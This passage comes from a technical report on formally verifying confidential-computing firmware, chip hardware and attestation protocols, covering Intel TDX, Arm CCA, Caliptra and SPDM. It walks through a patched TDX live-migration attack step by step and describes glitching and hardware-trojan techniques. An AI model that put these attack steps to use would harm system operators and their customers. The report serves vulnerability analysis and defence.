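The tool also needs a starting state and a statement of what should happen. Engineers supply these in a proof harness, a small program that surrounds the function and leaves the firmware itself unchanged. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, built harnesses for the TDX Module together with Intel. One of them concerns TDH.MNG.KEY.CONFIG, the function that sets up a virtual machine's encryption key. In simplified form, it does the following:

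```c
state   = any_value();
address = any_value();
assume(!valid_address(address) && valid_state(state));
result  = key_config(address, &state);
assert(result == ERROR_INVALID_ADDRESS);
```

The "assume" line is the precondition and the "assert" line is the postcondition. Together they require the function to return the right error code for every invalid address, in every valid state of the module. Beyer and colleagues focused on invalid requests because developers' tests usually cover the valid ones, and nobody can list every way a request might be wrong.

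Much of the difficulty is in defining a valid state. If the definition is too narrow, the proof leaves out situations that can occur, and if it contradicts itself, the proof covers nothing. Beyer and colleagues took their definitions from Intel's published specification, which they had to interpret where it was ambiguous. As a safeguard, the harness can check that the definition still holds when the function returns. Beyer and colleagues also added tasks that test whether a tool can get past the preconditions.

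### A loose model of the hardware

The module uses special processor instructions, for example to produce the measurement reports for attestation, and a tool for C programs has no definition of what they do. Intel's programmers put such instructions in small wrapper functions, which a harness can replace with models. Beyer and colleagues wrote C equivalents for standard instructions. For the special ones, they started with a deliberately loose model that may return any value and assign any value to each variable the wrapper is allowed to change.

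If the firmware behaves correctly whatever the hardware returns, it also behaves correctly with the real hardware. The drawback is false alarms. For example, if an instruction only ever returns 0 or 1, the loose model might still return 7, and the tool would then report that the firmware mishandles 7. An engineer can then look up the instruction and restrict the model to 0 and 1. Beyer and colleagues refined a model only when it caused a false alarm, and most of their first models needed no refinement for the properties they had chosen. This takes much less work than modelling the whole processor.

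This argument has a gap, however, because the model is loose only about the outputs that the wrapper declares. If the real instruction changes anything else, the model is too strict about that change, and a proof based on the model may be wrong.

### What the tools managed

Beyer and colleagues chose 22 functions, 16 for the host and 6 for virtual machines, covering each stage in the life of the module and of a virtual machine. They extracted 418 verification tasks from the unmodified source code, each a single C file with one property for the tool to check. Some tasks concern the handling of invalid requests or registers that a function must not change. In others, the tool checks whether a function can finish with a particular status code, or whether the analysis can reach a given point. The study took ten to twelve person-months.

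They ran six well-known tools, with an hour of processor time for each task. Together, the tools solved 245 of the tasks, or 59 per cent. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while CPAchecker, Mopsa and Ultimate Automizer solved none.

"Solved" means that a tool reached the correct verdict on one task, not that 59 per cent of the firmware is secure. A solved task may show only that a function can return a certain code, and the study left out 86 of the module's functions. An unsolved task does not indicate a flaw either. The 59 per cent figure mostly measures how well the tools handle this kind of code, as an experiment with the harnesses shows. On the same firmware, the tools solved 245 tasks when the harness used each tool's built-in command to fill a data structure with unknowns, 41 when it filled the structure byte by byte, and only 2 when it went field by field.

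Many of the failures happened before any reasoning began. Firmware often uses C's "union" feature to read the same bits in several ways. For example, the module's 64-bit status code can be read as a single number or as a group of short fields. Ultimate Automizer failed on every task because it did not fully support unnamed unions inside other unions. CPAchecker could not read 141 tasks for similar reasons, and it crashed or ran out of time on the others.

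Memory layout causes a subtler problem. The module's attestation report must be exactly 1,024 bytes long, and it contains a field of 239 bytes followed by one of 17. Compilers normally insert unused bytes after a field of that length, so Intel's programmers added an instruction telling the compiler not to. Three of the tools did not handle these layout instructions correctly. A tool that ignores them analyses a slightly different program and can give a wrong answer without warning. According to Huang, the team has since written small test programs to catch such errors.

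Size was another obstacle. Some preconditions constrain every entry in a large table of memory pages, and the harness had to express them as loops. No tool got past these preconditions, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the checkpoints at the start of a function. Removing irrelevant code can help a great deal. In one case, Beyer and colleagues removed all the code that did not affect the property being checked, and a task that could not be solved within an hour then took seconds.

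Most of these problems look fixable. The project page for *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) lists nine defect reports to the tools' developers, four of them marked closed. The tasks are now part of an annual competition for verification tools, so the 59 per cent will probably rise. But a higher score would still cover only the properties in the tasks. Beyer and colleagues left out information flow between virtual machines and the effects of several processors calling the module at once, both of which matter for confidentiality. They also left out the integrity of complex data structures because they found no tool that could handle it.

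### Proving sequences of calls

The host has to call several functions in the right order to do anything useful. To set up a virtual machine, for example, it creates the machine's root record, configures the encryption key, adds several pages of control memory and then initialises the machine. Each function could be correct by itself and still leave the module in a state that the next function was not written to handle.

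Analysing the code of all these functions together is too much for the tools. Intel and Princeton University instead treat each function as a contract. Simplified contracts for the setup sequence might look like this:

| Function | Required before the call | Guaranteed after success |
|---|---|---|
| TDH.MNG.CREATE | An unused page | A key number is assigned |
| TDH.MNG.KEY.CONFIG | A key number is assigned | The key is configured |
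| TDH.MNG.ADDCX | The key is configured | There is one more control page |
| TDH.MNG.INIT | The key is configured and there are enough control pages | The virtual machine is initialised |

The tool first proves that each function's code fulfils its contract, assuming the condition in the middle column. To check the sequence, it then ignores the code and treats each call as producing any state that satisfies the guarantee. At this stage, it must prove each condition in the middle column from the guarantees of the earlier calls instead of assuming it. If someone removed the key configuration step, the state before TDH.MNG.ADDCX would have a key number but no configured key, and the proof would fail there.

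A Princeton thesis by Ateyeh (2025), *Formal Verification of Key Components of Intel TDX Firmware*, tried a modular approach on the creation sequence alone. The approach confirmed correct sequences and detected faulty ones. According to Huang, the later work covers eight sequences with 25 different functions, including starting the module and destroying a virtual machine. The tool finished all eight proofs, but without the contracts each one ran past a two-hour limit.

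This improves on checking functions separately, and the same division of labour would suit a GPU's boot chain, where each stage assumes what the previous one guarantees. But the eight sequences are ones a host would normally follow. A hostile host can call the functions in any order, deliberately pass them bad arguments and interrupt them halfway.

### Google's review of the same module

In mid-2025, security researchers at Google examined the module with Intel's help. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities, all of which Intel has fixed. The researchers reviewed a later release than the one Beyer and colleagues used, so the code was not identical, but three of the functions involved in the vulnerabilities had been in the earlier study.

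The most serious vulnerability gave a hostile host complete control over a protected virtual machine. It concerns live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The host at the destination creates an empty virtual machine and calls an import function, which fills in the settings from the source. One of these settings is a debug flag that lets the host read all the machine's memory, so the import function rejects any virtual machine with the flag on.

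The import can take a while, and the function returns control to the host if an interrupt arrives. At that point the module still records the virtual machine as uninitialised, which means that the host may also call TDH.MNG.INIT, the function for building a new one. The attack uses this opening:

1. The host starts the import and interrupts it after the settings have arrived.
2. It calls TDH.MNG.INIT with the debug flag on and an invalid value in a later field.
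3. TDH.MNG.INIT allows debugging for new virtual machines, so it writes the flag. It then reaches the invalid field and returns an error, but does not undo the write.
4. The host resumes the import, which does not check the flag again.

The host can then read the virtual machine's memory and the key that protects the migration. Intel fixed this by adding a state that begins when an import starts and makes TDH.MNG.INIT unavailable.

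TDH.MNG.INIT was one of the 22 functions in the verification study, where the tools solved 11 of its 33 tasks. Solving all 33 would probably not have exposed this attack. The function noticed the invalid field and returned an error, which is the kind of behaviour that the error-handling properties demand. The property that it violated is a different one:

TDH.MNG.INIT returns an error ⇒ the virtual machine's settings are unchanged

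This is a statement about a single function, and a capable tool would easily find the counterexample. However, the settings are part of a complex data structure, and Beyer and colleagues had excluded the integrity of such structures. The proofs about sequences would help only if someone included a sequence in which a call fails during an unfinished import, and wrote contracts that describe what a function may change when it fails.

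| Vulnerability | Functions affected | In the 22-function study? | Property that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host makes a migrating virtual machine debuggable | TDH.MNG.INIT, during an import | TDH.MNG.INIT only (11 of 33 tasks solved) | Failed calls leave settings unchanged |
| Host reads up to 8 kilobytes of the module's memory | Import functions | No | No reads outside a buffer |
| Speculative leak to the host | TDH.MNG.KEY.FREEID and TDH.MNG.VPFLUSHDONE | Yes (16 of 17 and 19 of 21 tasks solved) | No leakage, including through speculation |
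| Speculative leak to the host | Functions that bind a migration service | No | The same |
| Speculative leak to a virtual machine | Handlers for special processor registers | No | The same |

The 8-kilobyte leak is an ordinary memory error. The code subtracts 8 from an unsigned 32-bit count of the bytes remaining without first checking that at least 8 remain. If the count is 0, it becomes 4,294,967,288, and the function keeps reading past the end of the buffer. Proofs that code has no run-time errors, such as those NVIDIA does in SPARK, are designed to catch out-of-bounds reads like this. Catching this one would only have required someone to get the tools to work on the import functions.

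The three speculative leaks are harder to deal with. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, where an attacker can detect them by timing. In TDH.MNG.KEY.FREEID, a failed address lookup leaves a pointer unset, and the function exits. The processor may predict that the lookup succeeded and briefly use whatever value the attacker left where the pointer is stored. The rules of C exclude this behavior, so a proof about the C program doesn't cover it. The tools solved 16 of the 17 tasks for this function, and all 16 results can be correct even though the function leaks.

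Swidowski and colleagues also found a fault in some of the module's assembly routines, including the one that copies memory, which the module uses constantly. The routine counts down the bytes in a processor register, but its declaration does not mark the register as changed, so the compiler could reuse the old value and corrupt memory. They found no place in the compiled module where this had happened. Beyer and colleagues print the same routine as an example of code that tools fail to recognise. Their harnesses replace assembly with models, and this gap in the loose hardware model means their proofs could not have revealed the wrong declaration.

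Formal tools gave Google's reviewers little direct help. They tried one, Frama-C, but all its memory warnings were false alarms, again because it mishandled unions. An AI model was more useful. The reviewers gave Google's Gemini the code of 97 functions and handlers, one at a time, and asked it to look for speculative leaks. It produced about 200 reports in five hours. After three days of sorting, 16 distinct cases remained. Intel had already fixed nine of them, and five were new and led to the three speculative vulnerabilities in the table. A search like this can't show that no leaks remain, but it found some that the proofs didn't cover.

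All five vulnerabilities were in the latest production release when Google's team examined it, so a customer who checked an attestation at that time would have seen a genuine, up-to-date module. Until the fix is fully deployed, Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check that their attestation reports show migration support switched off. Switching it off removes at least the worst of the five.

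### A deeper proof of a prototype

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) does a similar job to TDX on Arm processors and also relies on firmware. SoS-VO's *The First Formal Verification of a Prototype of Arm CCA Firmware* reports that researchers at Columbia University and Arm proved the security and correctness of an early prototype of that firmware. The proof covers several things the TDX study left out, including processors that run the firmware at the same time and share its page tables, and C and assembly code that call each other. The result depends on a specification and a hardware model, so SoS-VO's description of formal verification as a way to prove software and hardware "absolutely correct" is too strong.

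The Arm proof's greater depth took more human work. Beyer and colleagues note that the proof used Coq, an interactive prover in which people construct the argument themselves. They also describe later projects that applied CBMC and ESBMC, two of the tools from the TDX study, to Arm's reference firmware. Those projects generated the preconditions and postconditions from Arm's published machine-readable specification, so engineers did not have to interpret a manual. Intel could make outside checks of its module easier by publishing a specification in the same form.

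### What AI-written proofs cost

The usual benchmark for the effort a deep proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), its verification took about 22 person-years, or about two and a half person-years per thousand lines. Few vendors would put that much work into firmware they revise several times a year.

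AI has changed this quickly. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 to show why language models struggled with such proofs. Its solution combined a specially trained model that proposed one proof step at a time with a separate program that repaired faulty steps. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* gave whole lemmas to Claude Code to prove, though it is a general programming agent with no special training in proof.

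In September, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) published a proof of an entire kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work, including developing the method, took 102 days, or a little over half a person-year even if both worked on it full time. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but a proof checker verifies it, so nobody has to read it. The verification work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

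The two kernels are not equally hard to verify, and the seL4 project also proved security properties that the xv6 proof does not cover. But xv6, like ordinary firmware, has features that make proofs difficult, such as several processors sharing memory, and its programmers did not write it with verification in mind.

The xv6 proof also has the advantage over the TDX study of covering the compiled kernel rather than the source code. It covers the exact machine instructions and what each one does to the registers, so it would not miss an error caused by a wrong declaration to the compiler. This suits attestation, because a relying party could compare the attested hash with the hash of the file in the theorem, without trusting the compiler or rebuilding the firmware.

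Even when agents make proofs easier to produce, people still need to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote instructions to the agents about three times as long as their paper, and they were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their main theorem describes what may appear on the console. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, though anyone can run xv6 and see that it works. More importantly for confidential computing, they did not prove that one process cannot learn another's secrets. An agent could have helped to prove that a failed call to TDH.MNG.INIT leaves the settings unchanged, or to discover that it doesn't, but someone would first have had to think of checking that property.

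Even when proofs become easier to produce, someone must also supply a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal description of RISC-V processors and found a bug in it. They had to write their own models of the shared memory, the disk controller and the other devices, and the proof checker cannot detect mistakes in those models.

For GPU firmware, the lack of a complete hardware model may become a bigger obstacle than the missing source code. NVIDIA's driver package includes signed firmware images, and a proof about machine code does not require the source, though it would be much harder without it. The FSP and the GSP are RISC-V processors, so the public RISC-V model could describe their standard instructions. It does not describe the key fuses, encryption hardware and access controls around the processors, and NVIDIA has not published enough detail for anyone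 else to do so.

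## From verified design to the physical chip

A firmware proof assumes that the processor carries out every instruction as the model describes. On a real chip, this depends on whether the instruction-set specification covers every situation that matters, whether the circuit design follows the specification, and whether the factory made the circuit as designed. If any of these conditions fails, the chip can be insecure even though the proof is valid.

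### A gap in the RISC-V specification

In 2021, NVIDIA's red team found an example of the first problem, a RISC-V flaw, while attacking SPARK firmware whose developers had proved it free of run-time errors. According to AdaCore, the team found the flaw after decompiling the binary with an extension of Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool. Matrosov and Zabrocki (2021) presented the exercise at DEF CON in *Glitching RISC-V chips*.

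The weakness concerns MTVEC, a register that is meant to hold the address of the firmware's error handler. A RISC-V processor jumps to the address in this register when an error occurs, such as an illegal instruction. MITRE's *CVE-2021-1104*, the public vulnerability record that NVIDIA filed, attributes the problem to the RISC-V manual, which did not define the register's initial state. Firmware can set the register, but an error before then would send the processor to an address that the firmware did not set. An attacker who could place code at that address and cause an error early enough might take over the processor.

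Correct start-up code shouldn't cause such an error, so the attacker has to disturb the hardware. For example, a brief drop in the supply voltage can make a processor skip or misread an instruction. Engineers call this a glitch. RISC-V International's *Glitching RISC-V chips* (2021) describes the risk as fault injection under physical attack, and AdaCore reports that the team glitched an NVIDIA chip to exploit it.

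The SPARK proof could not have exposed the weakness, because ordinary SPARK code does not refer to MTVEC and GNATprove assumes that the processor executes every instruction correctly, even though a glitch can make it fail to do so. A model of the machine that allowed MTVEC to start with any value and an error to occur at any moment could have exposed it. Chip designers can fix this weakness by making the circuit set MTVEC to a safe address at reset. The weakness matters more to an export-control authority than to a cloud customer, because the authority's adversary physically has the chip.

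### Proving that a core follows its specification

Designers describe a digital circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which software tools later turn into a physical layout. The code defines registers, which hold values, and rules for computing their next values at each clock tick. A tool can prove that a circuit always has some property by showing that the property holds after reset and that every tick preserves it. This is induction, as in the loop in the Copy example, and engineers often have to supply extra invariants for the proof to work. A "bounded" proof takes less computation but covers only a fixed number of ticks, and on a one-gigahertz chip a hundred ticks last a ten-millionth of a second.

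*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents unbounded proofs for nearly all of CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's extension of the small open-source RISC-V core Ibex. CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary pointers with ones that carry the range of addresses they may access, and the hardware enforces that range. Microsoft had already defined each instruction in Sail, a formal language for instruction sets. The theorem is that if the core and the Sail specification start in the same state, they read and write memory in the same way forever.

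The work revealed around 30 bugs. One was in the check that every memory access has to pass. To test whether an access of w bytes at address a stayed below an upper limit t, the core compared a with t − w. If t was 0 and w was 4, the subtraction wrapped round to 4,294,967,292, and the core allowed accesses outside the permitted range. The 8-kilobyte leak in Intel's TDX Module came from the same kind of mistake. Intel could fix its leak with an update, which isn't possible for a circuit after manufacture.

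Ploix and colleagues also verified the original Ibex core and found two bugs. In one, when firmware changes the memory-protection rules with a particular type of instruction, the core checks the next instruction against the old rules. The researchers do not consider this a significant vulnerability, but extensive conventional testing had missed it. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes Ibex as the main processor in OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip.

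The theorem assumes that the core's starting state matches the specification's, which Ploix and colleagues have not proved. The MTVEC weakness was also in a starting state. The proof leaves out debug mode, bus errors, and the multiplication and division instructions. The theorem doesn't rule out timing leaks either, because it compares what the core reads and writes but not how long it takes. VeriCHERI, a separate verification project, found a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex that in principle lets an attacker learn a little about any word in memory.

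### Following a secret through a circuit

A core can follow its specification perfectly while the circuit around it exposes a key. Information-flow tracking looks for this. The engineer marks a secret, and the tool attaches a label to every signal that the secret can influence. Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, distinguish explicit flows, where the circuit copies data, from implicit ones, where the secret decides whether something else happens. This fragment contains one of each:

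```systemverilog
assign out = debug ? key : 0;      // explicit
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (key[0]) done <= 1;           // implicit
```

The second rule never copies the key, but anyone who sees "done" change to 1 learns that the key's first bit is 1. The engineer states the requirement as an assertion that no information flows from the key to the output, which tools write roughly as follows:

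assert iflow(key =/=> out)

This is the definition of secrecy from the first section, applied to wires.

A tool can first look for any path from the key to the output. If there is none, the key cannot leak that way. The fragment has a path, but it is open only when "debug" is 1, so the tool must prove that "debug" can never be 1 on a chip in a customer's hands. Engineers can instead simulate the circuit and watch whether the label reaches the output. If it does, they have found a flow, but if it doesn't, they have ruled one out only for the inputs they tried.

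Meza, Restuccia and colleagues applied the technique to the controller of OpenTitan's one-time programmable (OTP) memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation, in *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust* (2023). The controller contains a random key that it uses to scramble other keys, protecting them from physical attack. Rizzo and Oberg state the requirement in words as "RndCnstKey should not be read on the OTP outputs" in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*.

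The analysis found that the key never reached the controller's outputs in unscrambled form, but intermediate values of the key did appear at the output of the scrambler, a block inside the controller. Rizzo and Oberg considered the risk low because the controller protects those values before anything leaves it, but the OpenTitan team fixed the leak anyway. Both men had an interest in a good result, since Rizzo represented OpenTitan and Oberg's company, Cycuity, sells the tool.

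IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes the study as simulation-based. The leak is therefore certain, but the reassuring result about the outputs is not proved for every input. The check also covered only the open design. According to OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, the open-source controller works with a proprietary memory block that handles both normal and debug accesses. A leak through that block's debug port would not violate any property of the open RTL.

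### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into their own products. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification lists data-centre GPUs among the intended devices, along with CPUs, network cards and storage. Caliptra measures firmware and signs attestations, as the security processors on NVIDIA's GPUs do. Microsoft founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA, according to its article *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). NVIDIA's role in the project does not show that any particular GPU contains Caliptra, and the H100 has its own root of trust, the FSP.

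Anyone can download Caliptra's RTL, firmware, test benches and validation results. The full version 2.1 subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, 62 per cent of them for cryptography and key handling. The design is small enough for outsiders to study in detail, and several have.

It is less clear which parts have formal proofs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Documentation* lists proofs for the block that performs elliptic-curve cryptography, which Caliptra uses to check firmware signatures. Bryankel credits independent firms with formal verification but does not name the firms or the blocks. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* home page lists Lubis EDA, which specialises in formal verification, as a project member but does not credit it with the proofs. The proofs of Ibex do not apply to Caliptra, which uses a different RISC-V core, the VeeR EL2.

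The most detailed outside analysis concerns Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker who measures a chip's power use can sometimes work out a key, so the accelerator splits each secret into two random shares. With arithmetic modulo 3,329, for example, the secret 5 might become 3,000 and 334, which add up to 3,334 and leave a remainder of 5. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The protection fails if any wire carries a value that depends on both shares in a way that reveals information about the secret.

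The first release had problems of this kind. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) describes how Karabulut and Azarderakhsh demonstrated a power-measurement attack on the accelerator's signature circuit. Saarinen then reviewed the RTL and reported that the circuit did not keep the key fully split while signing.

Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, searched the whole accelerator, about 1.17 million cells, for wires that might depend on both shares. Checking each clock tick separately took 8.7 seconds. When they followed values across ticks, 12 of the 30 protected modules that had looked clean no longer did. They then looked more closely at 363 suspicious wires in one module of 5,543 cells. They proved that 198 of these wires reveal nothing to an attacker who observes a single wire, and left the other 165 for the designers to review. Some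 of the 165 may also be safe, because the test is conservative. The proofs don't cover an attacker who combines values from several wires, or the brief stray values that appear on a wire while its signal settles.

#### What reviewers found

NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware in 2023, before the first full release. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes the most serious flaw in the boot ROM, which let the rest of the chip interfere with the hash accelerator so that Caliptra verified a clean image but loaded a malicious one. The developers had written the firmware in Rust, which prevents most memory errors but not this kind of swap. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) reports 26 vulnerabilities in total, all of which the Caliptra team fixed before publication.

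In *Mjolnir* (November 2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues used AI agents to audit six firmware and RTL targets in Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project, OpenPRoT. They gave the agents each project's threat model and had them reproduce suspected flaws with the project's own test tools. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. The count includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access.

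The audit was possible because these projects are open, and finding 64 bugs in well-reviewed projects should lower confidence in closed designs too. But the audit cannot show that few bugs remain, because the system found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware when MacDonald and colleagues tested it with the stronger of two AI models. Firmware bugs can usually be fixed, but an error in the RTL or the boot ROM stays in every chip already made.

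#### What the integrating company has to add

CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use the Caliptra code unmodified. Its specification leaves them responsible for the foundry's own components, the analogue circuits, the physical countermeasures, testing after manufacture, and certification. It also excludes factory security. Kisliakov and colleagues consider hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltage or current among the best defences against glitching, and the company integrating Caliptra would have to provide these sensors.

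The company also has to connect Caliptra to the rest of the chip correctly. In the version that NCC Group reviewed, another component of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checked the firmware's signature but could not measure the component that loaded it. Kisliakov and colleagues concluded that this component, not Caliptra, was the real starting point for the chip's measurements. Even a perfect proof of Caliptra would therefore not have settled whether the chip's attestation was complete.

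The NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), an open design much simpler than a data-centre GPU, shows how one block can depend on its neighbours. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the accelerator's other units. Each request has 50 bits: 16 for an address, 32 for data and 2 for the request type. None of these bits identifies the sender or its privileges.

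An automated AI workflow planned simulation tests that sent the module 31 requests. The module accepted all of them. It forwarded 30 to the units they addressed, including units that read and write memory, and sent the last, whose address belonged to no unit, to an internal dummy. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues do not claim that products containing NVDLA are vulnerable, because the surrounding chip may block untrusted requests before they reach the module. A proof about NVDLA would have to assume such a filter, and whoever builds the chip would have to prove that the filter exists and that nothing can bypass it.

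### From circuit design to silicon

Software tools convert the finished RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Further tools turn the netlist into a layout that gives the position and shape of every component. The foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon. A proof about the RTL does not cover changes that someone makes during these steps.

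Chip companies routinely use equivalence checkers to prove that the netlist computes the same results as the RTL. This catches most faults in the conversion, but it does not guarantee secrecy. Suppose a secret is split into shares a and b, with secret = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The RTL adds a random number r like this:

(a ⊕ r) ⊕ b

No wire in this circuit carries the secret by itself. A conversion tool might rearrange the expression to save space:

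(a ⊕ b) ⊕ r

The rearranged circuit gives the same result for every input, so the equivalence checker accepts it, but one wire now carries the secret, a ⊕ b. Designers have to prevent such rearrangements or repeat the leakage analysis on the netlist.

A hardware trojan is a deliberate change to the circuit. Someone with access to the layout might add a few hundred gates that detect a particular 64-bit value and, when it arrives, force the signature check to return "valid". Random testing would almost certainly miss the trojan, because a year of tests at a billion values a second would cover only about 0.17 per cent of the possible values. Attestation doesn't reveal the change either, because the firmware is unaltered and the chip still signs its measurements with a genuine key.

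Faults can also occur by accident. A speck of dust might leave the wire that signals "invalid" permanently at zero, so the chip would accept every firmware image. The chip would still start normally with genuine firmware, so the factory would notice the fault only if it tested that wire or tried an invalid signature. Factories test for stuck wires, but a relying party has to trust that they tested this chip properly.

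### Looking inside the chip

The direct way to find a trojan is to take a chip apart. A laboratory opens the package, photographs the top layer with an electron microscope, removes that layer and continues down to the transistors. Software joins the images and compares them with the design layout. This destroys the chip and takes a great deal of work for a large one such as an H100, which has about 80 billion transistors. Some alterations are also hard to see. For instance, changing a transistor's chemical doping can leave its shape and wiring unchanged.

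Images that match the layout file show that the foundry made what it was asked to make, but they will also match if the alteration was already in the file. A government that has examined the RTL therefore needs to compare the images with the RTL itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list this comparison as an open research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They expect that states could evade checks based on chip security features until researchers make substantial progress on problems like this one. It is therefore uncertain how often an inspection would catch a small alteration in a leading AI chip.

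### How much sampling can reveal

Because inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of a large shipment has been altered. The probability that a randomly chosen chip is unaltered is 0.99, and the probability that 300 such chips are all unaltered is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

The chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is therefore 1 − 0.049, or about 95 per cent. If nobody finds an altered chip, the buyer can conclude only that an alteration rate of 1 per cent or more would probably have shown up, not that the shipment is 95 per cent certain to be clean.

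The sum assumes that the buyer chooses the chips at random from the whole shipment, and that the supplier can't predict the choice or swap chips afterwards. Above all, it assumes that the inspectors recognise an altered chip when they see one. If a fraction p of the chips is altered and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n samples is:

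1 − (1 − p × d)^n

| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance that 300 samples reveal the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |

The second row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that each inspection has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, but altered chips from one source are likely to share an alteration. If the microscope cannot show that kind of change, it will miss it in all 300 chips.

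Sampling works best against an attacker who alters the masks, because the same change then appears in every chip made from them. Inspecting one chip would reveal it if the inspectors could recognise it. Finding rarer alterations takes more samples. If 0.1 per cent of chips were altered, a buyer would have to destroy nearly 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

Sampling is almost useless against an attack on one device. If one chip in a shipment of 10,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the buyer would need to destroy 9,500 chips to raise that to 95 per cent. An attacker could also wait until the sampling is over and replace a chip on its way to a particular data centre. Signed manufacturing records might help to show who had handled the chip, but not what is inside it. Taking the chip apart could show that, but would destroy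 it.

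## Proving the attestation protocol

Proofs about firmware and circuits cover what happens inside a chip. A relying party sees only messages, which pass through a machine whose operator can read, delay or replace them. Attestation therefore also needs a sound protocol, which is the set of rules for who sends which message and when. Researchers prove the protocol sound separately from verifying the code that implements it.

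### Messages, an attacker and a search

A symbolic model treats messages as expressions rather than strings of bits. A signature on message m with private key k is simply sign(m, k), and the model has one equation for checking it:

verify(sign(m, k), m, pk(k)) = true

Here pk(k) is the matching public key. By assumption, the model's cryptography is perfect, so nobody can produce sign(m, k) without k or work out k from the signature. The attacker controls the network and can build new messages from anything it has seen.

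Tamarin, a widely used tool for such models, describes each participant by rules. In a minimal attestation protocol, the device might need only this one:

```
rule Report:
  [ In(n), !Key(d, k), Loaded(d, m) ]
  --[ Reports(d, n, m) ]->
  [ Out(<m, sign(<n, m>, k)>), Loaded(d, m) ]
```

The first line of the rule lists what it needs: a challenge n from the network, the key k of device d, and the measurement m of the firmware that d has loaded. The last line sends out m and a signature covering both n and m. The middle line is a label for use in the security property. The verifier has similar rules, which create a fresh random n and attach the label Accepts(d, n, m) when a valid signature arrives. The main property is then:

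Accepts(d, n, m) at time j ⇒ Reports(d, n, m) at some earlier time i

This is the authentication claim from the opening section: if a verifier accepts a measurement, the genuine device reported it in this session.

Tamarin proves this by searching exhaustively for a counterexample and finding none. It starts by assuming that the verifier accepted but the device never reported, then works backwards. Either device d or the attacker must have produced the sign(<n, m>, k) that the verifier received. If device d produced it, the label Reports would be present, which contradicts the assumption. If the attacker produced it, the attacker must have had k, but no rule sends k to the network. Neither case is possible, so the property holds for any number of devices and sessions, in any order.

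If the designer had left n out of the signature, the search would find an attack in which the attacker records a report, the operator loads vulnerable firmware, and the attacker then answers a new challenge with the old report. The search may never finish on large protocols, so researchers often have to guide it with intermediate results, or lemmas.

The property depends on k staying secret, and the proof fails if researchers add a rule that gives k to the attacker. It also doesn't establish where device d is. An operator could forward the challenge to a genuine device in another building and pass on the answer, and the property would still hold.

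### How SPDM works

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) comes from the DMTF, an industry standards body whose members include AMD, Intel, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Huawei. A "requester" starts the exchange and a "responder" answers. In NVIDIA's system, according to Gu and colleagues, the requester is the driver in the customer's virtual machine and the responder runs on the GSP. The two first agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. They can then take four steps:

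1. **Certificate.** The requester fetches the device's certificate chain and checks it up to a root that it trusts.
2. **Challenge.** The requester sends a random number. The device signs it together with a transcript of the conversation, which shows that the device holds the private key for its certificate.
3. **Measurement.** The requester sends another random number and asks for measurements. The device returns them, with a signature if both sides support this.
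4. **Key exchange.** The two sides agree on a secret that they will use to encrypt everything afterwards.

The requester may skip the challenge and the measurements. A compliant device can also return unsigned measurements, which prove nothing to anyone who distrusts the network.

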